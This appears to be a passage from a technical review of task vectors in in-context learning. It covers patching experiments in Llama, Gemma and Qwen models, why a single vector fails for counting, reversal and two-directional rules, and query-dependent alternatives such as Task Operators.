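Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, found a finer division in a task with a structured answer. Llama-3-8B had to turn a description of a car into a short JSON record listing the car's colour, city and model, in that order. The prompt contained seven demonstrations, each with an arrow between the description and the record.

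As the model wrote a new record without demonstrations, the researchers replaced the current token's layer 15 activations at every step. They tried the activation vector from each token of the last demonstration's record in turn and checked whether the model then predicted the right next token. In their example, the vector from the arrow did not produce even the opening bracket. The first useful vector came from the token that opens the record, just before the word "color". The vectors were also specific to their positions. At the colon before the colour value, only the vector from the corresponding colon worked, although the colons before the city and model values look identical.

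They then measured the average probability of the correct token over 100 pairs of prompts and test descriptions.

| Token to predict | No patch | Vector at the arrow | Vector from the matching place |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| The word "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The word "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
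| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The rows for the three attribute names are weak evidence for separate task representations, because the names are the same in every record and a vector could succeed just by containing the next word. The rows for the colours, cities and models are more convincing because these values differ between the demonstrations and the test. A vector taken before "green" in the demonstration helped the model write the new car's colour, so it must have conveyed something like "now give the colour".

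#### Length is not the main obstacle

Tikhonov and colleagues also built a collection of 3,096 tasks, most of them closer to everyday requests than to word puzzles. Another language model graded the answers for format and correctness. With one vector at the arrow, Llama-3-8B translated a whole sentence about a dystopian novel into French and turned "It's crucial to save water" into "Save water." But when it had to categorise "Banana, Pen, Shark", it only repeated the three words in different orders, and when it had to label each word's part of speech, it repeated the sentence. With demonstrations, it gave each word a category or label on both tasks.

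The French sentence is much longer than "Banana: Fruit", so length alone does not determine whether one vector is enough. A translation follows a single rule throughout, and the first French words show the model how to continue. Labelling requires the model to make a separate decision for each word and to switch between copying and classifying. Across the collection, patched answers scored higher for format than for correctness, which suggests that a vector often conveys what kind of answer to give but not everything the model needs to get it right.

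### When the model must prepare the input

In Gemma 3, task vectors also transferred poorly for two counting tasks with one-word answers, which ask how many of three words are colours or how many are fruits. For colours, "snake, gold, indigo" should give "two". The models' accuracy on both tasks rose substantially with more demonstrations, but even vectors from 32-shot prompts recovered less than half of it. The paper's first version listed a third exception, picking the middle word of five.

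In the same models, task vectors improved with more demonstrations when the task was to give the number of letters in a word or the position of the only colour in a list, so numbers themselves are not the problem. A model may have stored a word's length as a fact about the word, and it can find one colour with a single search. To count colours, it has to classify three words and combine the results.

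Li and colleagues suggest that tasks that require the model to track intermediate results may involve processing that a local vector does not capture. This processing may also occur in the few-shot run but fail to restart after the patch. The patch may also erase useful information from earlier layers.

Timing may explain part of the failure. In a few-shot prompt, the model has seen several counting examples before it reads "snake, gold, indigo", so it can mark "gold" and "indigo" as relevant at their own tokens. In a prompt without demonstrations, it reads these words before anything indicates that colours matter. The task vector is added only at the final colon and cannot change the activations at earlier words. Even a vector that fully described the task could therefore fail, because the later layers would have to both find and count the colours at the colon.

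Two earlier results make this explanation plausible. Bakalova and colleagues found that the model uses previous examples to prepare its representation of a query before the pre-answer token. Some models that count list items build up the count at the items themselves. But the DeepMind team did not patch the query tokens, so its experiments do not test the explanation directly.

### What one combined demonstration can express

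Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that a task vector works like a single demonstration made by combining the original ones. If so, it is mathematically unable to express a rule that no single demonstration could convey.

Their argument starts with a simplified transformer that has to infer a linear rule, y = Wx, from example pairs. Its attention is linear, which means that it uses similarity scores directly instead of converting them into proportions. For a query x, such a model can weight each example's output by the similarity between that example's input and the query. Apart from a constant factor, its prediction is

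y₁(x₁ · x) + y₂(x₂ · x) + … = W′x, where W′ = y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + …

Each example contributes a simple matrix, yᵢxᵢᵀ, and the sum of several can represent a complicated rule. At the token before the answer, however, the model combines the demonstrations with some weights β. The result has an input part and an output part:

x* = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …  and  y* = β₁y₁ + β₂y₂ + …

When researchers insert this vector into a prompt without demonstrations, it is the only example available, and the prediction is y*(x* · x). Because x* · x is a number, every prediction is a multiple of y*, so the matrix that maps x to the prediction has rank one.

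Suppose the task is to change the case of a letter, with "a" represented by (1, 0) and "A" by (0, 1). The demonstrations are "a → A" and "A → a". The last column uses equal weights, which give x* = y* = (1, 1).

| Query | Correct output | Prediction from two demonstrations | Prediction from one combined demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| A = (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

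The combined demonstration produces the same output for both letters. Other weights cannot give an exact answer either, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) are not multiples of one vector. Dong and colleagues prove that a rank-one matrix can map x to y and y back to x only if y equals x or −x.

An approximate answer is sometimes enough. With weights of 1 and −1, the combined demonstration maps "a" to (−1, 1) and "A" to (1, −1). The larger number is in the right place both times, so a model that picks the largest would be correct. This fails if the task also includes "b" and "B", because the largest number must then be able to appear in four different places, and the multiples of one vector allow at most two, one for positive multiples and one for negative ones.

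#### Rules that run in both directions

To test this prediction, the researchers gave Llama-7B tasks that combine a rule with its inverse. A prompt might contain "a → A, B → b, c → C", so the right operation depends on the query. Each prompt had ten demonstrations.

| Rule | Demonstrations, one direction | Task vector, one direction | Demonstrations, both directions | Task vector, both directions |
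|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 99% | 95% | 80% | 41% |
| Singular to plural | 88% | 78% | 76% | 51% |
| English to French | 83% | 84% | 54% | 35% |

Given demonstrations, Llama-7B could change the case of any letter, but with the task vector instead it was right only about half the time. The vector could lead the model to the correct letter, but not reliably to the correct case. It worked much better for copying (98 percent) and antonyms (73 percent, against 83 percent with demonstrations). These two tasks correspond to the two exceptions in the proof if opposites have roughly opposite representations.

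The proof cannot literally describe Llama-7B. A rank-one mapping with a single largest output could produce at most two different letters, yet the vector for upper case was correct on 91 percent of queries drawn from the whole alphabet. The model must get the letter from the query, which its later layers can still access, and the letter's capital form from its weights. The vector only has to select the operation, but it seems unable to select one operation for some queries and the inverse for others.

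It is less clear why a vector could not represent "change the case" as a single operation. The model may never have formed such a representation. When the prompt contains demonstrations of both kinds, the model could instead attend to those that resemble the query, as the categorisation circuit does when it looks up matching examples. The mixed results for English and French are also weak evidence, because the model struggled with that task even with the demonstrations.

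Separate evidence supports the idea that a vector combines demonstrations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, found that a function vector from several examples is close to a weighted sum of the vectors for the individual examples. The weights depend on the context, and attention moves towards more informative, less ambiguous examples. This does not show that the combined vector then acts as one demonstration. In the 2026 version of their paper, Dong and colleagues describe the vector more loosely, as a demonstration distilled from the originals.

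#### More vectors, or a vector that depends on the query

If one vector acts as one demonstration, several vectors should express more. Dong and colleagues tested this in Llama-13B by replacing the activations at every arrow of a few-shot prompt instead of only the last. On two-directional tasks with four demonstrations, accuracy was 67.2 percent without vectors, 70.4 percent with one and 72.5 percent with a vector at every arrow. Accuracy rose as expected, but the gain was small, and the prompts still contained ordinary demonstrations.

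Another solution is to let the vector change with the query. In *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026) run a model on many queries with and without demonstrations and record how the hidden state changes. They then fit a matrix M that predicts this change from h, the hidden state without demonstrations. For a new query, they add M·h to its hidden state.

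M can have a rank well above one, so it can represent rules that a single combined demonstration cannot. Using M improved average accuracy by 9.2 percent over earlier task-vector methods across eight classification datasets and five models. This shows that a fairly simple function of the query can imitate much of what demonstrations do. However, M was computed from many separate runs, so the result does not show that the model stores such a function at any token.

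### Replaying what the demonstrations do

Xiong and colleagues' Task Operators also depend on the query, but they are derived from how attention works rather than from a fitted approximation. As described earlier, an attention head's output satisfies u = w·u′ + b, where u′ is the head's output when it cannot attend to the demonstrations.

An attention head gives each visible token i a score sᵢ and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The weight is αᵢ = exp(sᵢ)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(sᵢ) over all visible tokens. The output is the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors vᵢ, which one can split into two parts:

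u = Σ αᵢvᵢ over the question's tokens + Σ αᵢvᵢ over the demonstrations' tokens.

The second sum is b, the information the head retrieves from the demonstrations. If the head could not attend to the demonstrations, the question's tokens would share all the attention. Their weights would be αᵢ′ = exp(sᵢ)/Z′, where Z′ is the sum over the question's tokens alone.

The two sets of weights differ only by a constant factor, since αᵢ = (Z′/Z)·αᵢ′. The first sum is therefore w·u′, where w = Z′/Z is the share of attention that remains on the question.

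A small example uses single numbers as values.

| Token | exp(score) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration token | 4 | 10 |
| Second demonstration token | 2 | 5 |
| First question token | 3 | 2 |
| Second question token | 1 | 6 |

Here Z is 10 and Z′ is 4, so w is 0.4. Without the demonstrations, the output would be u′ = (3 × 2 + 1 × 6)/4 = 3. The demonstrations contribute b = 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 5. The identity gives u = 0.4 × 3 + 5 = 6.2, which equals the weighted average of all four values.

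The example also shows why a fixed addition can give the wrong output. The demonstrations raised the output from 3 to 6.2, an increase of 3.2. Adding 3.2 for another question with u′ = 8 and the same w and b would give 11.2, but the correct output is 0.4 × 8 + 5 = 8.2. The demonstrations add information and also reduce the influence of the question's own tokens, and a fixed addition captures only an average of the two effects.

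Xiong and colleagues tested the operator's two parts, scaling and addition, separately at the template tokens in Qwen3-4B. On translation, where the full operator works well, each part alone scored zero, even after refitting. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, scaling alone was enough, reaching 79.8 percent against 79.6 percent for the full operator at the same tokens. Qwen3-4B already solved 74.5 percent of these problems without demonstrations, so it probably needed less information from them.

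The identity is exact for each input, but the replay is an approximation because it averages w and b over a set of prompts. This works well when a head retrieves much the same information for every question. If a head instead looks up demonstrations that match the query, b changes with the query, and averaging would mix the labels "foo" and "bar" in the earlier categorisation task.

#### Which positions matter

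Xiong and colleagues replayed the operators at the template tokens around the question, the content words of the question, and the tokens of the answer as the model wrote it. All the content words shared one averaged operator in each layer, and so did all the answer tokens. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, including a task that removes repeated items.

| Replay at | Translation | List reversal | Removing repeats | School mathematics |
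|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template only | 67.19% | 7.81% | 9.38% | 79.61% |
| Template and content | 66.41% | 17.97% | 2.34% | 77.26% |
| Template and answer | 67.19% | 8.59% | 10.94% | 85.44% |
| All three | 67.19% | 39.06% | 17.19% | 86.20% |
| No replay, eight demonstrations | 69.53% | 43.75% | 24.22% | 89.39% |

The content and answer tokens contributed nothing beyond the template in translation but accounted for most of the effect in list reversal. There, adding the content tokens raised accuracy by about 10 points and adding the answer tokens raised it by less than 1, but adding both raised it by 31. The model apparently has to prepare the list as it reads and use that preparation as it writes, and a vector present only at the final colon can't support either step.

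These percentages are all-or-nothing scores, because each corresponds to a whole number of the 128 test questions (10 correct for the template alone and 50 for all three kinds of token). They therefore look worse than the DeepMind scores, which give credit for each word. If a model got each of five words right 60 percent of the time, independently, it would get only about 8 percent of the lists entirely right. A single vector can therefore support reversal to some extent in one study and score 1.6 percent in the other without contradiction.

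The difference in scoring does not explain the improvement from 8 to 39 percent, though, because both figures come from the same test. The template condition also covers many layers and all the question's format tokens, so patching too few layers does not fully explain the low score. For this task, the demonstrations also have relevant effects on other tokens.

#### Combining separate batches

The operators also offer an unusual way to test whether demonstrations need to build on one another. When Xiong and colleagues extracted them from increasingly long prompts with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on reversal and on removing repeats rose and then fell. They attribute the decline to w approaching zero as demonstrations take up nearly all the attention, which makes the replay less stable.

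They avoided this by splitting the demonstrations into batches of eight, extracting an operator from each batch, and averaging the operators. Accuracy then never fell as they added batches, and with 64 demonstrations it was higher than that of an ordinary prompt on the task of removing repeats.

Demonstrations in different batches cannot influence one another, so this improvement does not depend on the model refining a representation from the first example to the last. More demonstrations can help at least partly because their separate contributions are averaged. This result covers three tasks that change or rearrange text in one model, and examples within each batch could still interact.

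### How much of the sparsity comes from the method

A task vector changes only one token at one layer, so a map of restored accuracy can look sparse simply because most individual patches are too small to have an effect.

For translation, sparsity across tokens still holds under the much less restrictive replay test, because replaying the content and answer tokens along with the template recovered no more accuracy than replaying the template alone. Sparsity across layers is more doubtful, because in Qwen3-4B a task vector at a single layer recovered much less accuracy than replaying the template at every layer.

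Xiong and colleagues also mapped which combinations of layer and token matter in Llama-3.1-8B by switching off the operator at one combination at a time. For converting text to upper case, most of the important combinations were template tokens in certain layers. For reversal, importance was spread across template tokens, content tokens and some of the answer, and for removing repeats it centred on the answer. They describe all three patterns as sparse but task-specific. Even this test can exaggerate sparsity, because if two combinations contain the same information, switching off either one alone has little effect and both look unimportant.

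#### A patch can lose to the remaining demonstrations

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, report a more extreme contrast between one token and many. They gave Llama-3.2-3B five demonstrations of one task and tried to make it perform another by replacing activations with averages from prompts for the second task. Replacing only the last token of the demonstrations or only the first token of the query never succeeded at any of the 28 layers, although a probe at the last demonstration token identified the task perfectly.

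Replacing all the demonstrations' output tokens at layer 8 had a strong effect on some pairs of tasks. When the prompt showed how to repeat a word, the model instead wrote it in capitals in 94 percent of 50 trials. Replacing only the input tokens, or only the last demonstration, had no effect. The average over all 56 ordered pairs was 16.7 percent, and only seven pairs reached 50 percent.

These results are compatible with the success of ordinary task vectors, because Cheng and Zhang did not patch the pre-answer token, where Hendel and colleagues found that a vector usually overrides conflicting demonstrations. Patching one label token also leaves four demonstrations of the original task intact, so its failure shows redundancy rather than an absence of task information. Patching all the output tokens worked, which fits the evidence that models gather task information from labels. But much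 of what transferred may have been the form of the output, since adding a full stop after the capitalised word reduced transfer to zero.

#### What trained vectors can do

At the other extreme, a very small intervention can be enough if researchers train it. In *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026) add two trained vectors to the input embeddings, the activations that enter the first layer. They add one to the final token and the words that introduce the answer, and the other to most of the remaining question tokens. On Hendel and colleagues' 18 simple tasks, this outperformed 15 demonstrations across five language models.

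The second of the two vectors changes many tokens, and both act through every layer, so together they are not clearly an even more compact task representation. The researchers also trained the vectors on the correct answers to up to 256 queries per task, so the vectors need not resemble anything the model forms from a prompt. They show how little input can elicit a task the model can already do, but they don't show where the model represents that task when it processes demonstrations.

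Together, the methods support a sparse account of simple tasks, in which the usable effects are concentrated at a few template tokens but span more layers than a single patch can reach. For reversal, counting and similar tasks, a search for one effective vector is likely to miss part of the process. This does not by itself favour gradual accrual, because the replay changes only the tokens of the current question and answer and so cannot show whether a representation grows between earlier demonstrations. The results do suggest that "just in time" can cover the whole period in which the model reads and answers a question, not only the token before the answer.

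### Steering a task with several parts

An intervention at the start of an answer may therefore control only the first part. Li and colleagues advise restoring task representations at the boundaries between subtasks. For example, to make a model write "ally, Apple", one would insert the antonym vector at the colon and, after the model writes "ally", the vector for the company task at the comma.

Keeping the first vector in place throughout the answer would be a poor substitute, because it could push the model to give opposites where it should name companies. Xiong and colleagues' generation operator averages over all answer tokens, so it would have a similar problem in a mixed task and would probably need a separate average for each part.

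Repeated insertion is still unreliable. Suppose the first vector works 90 percent of the time and each later one works 40 percent of the time, which is near the upper end of the comma results. If the successes are independent, a three-part answer would be fully correct only about 14 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4). Checking only the first word would greatly overstate how well the intervention works.

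Long answers do not always require repeated intervention. Ding and colleagues applied two trained vectors only to the prompt, not to the generated words, and raised a vision-language model's caption score from 107 to 131, above the 125 it reached with 32 demonstrations. A caption is one continuous task, like the translated sentence, so the model can follow its own earlier words. New vectors should matter most where the rule changes and the preceding text does not reveal the change.

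Other tasks need an earlier intervention instead of a repeated one. To steer a model towards counting colours or reversing a list, one should probably change its activations while it reads the words, because a vector added at the colon comes too late to affect the preparation. The reversal results also suggest continuing the intervention while the model writes, since a vector at the colon covers too little of the answer.
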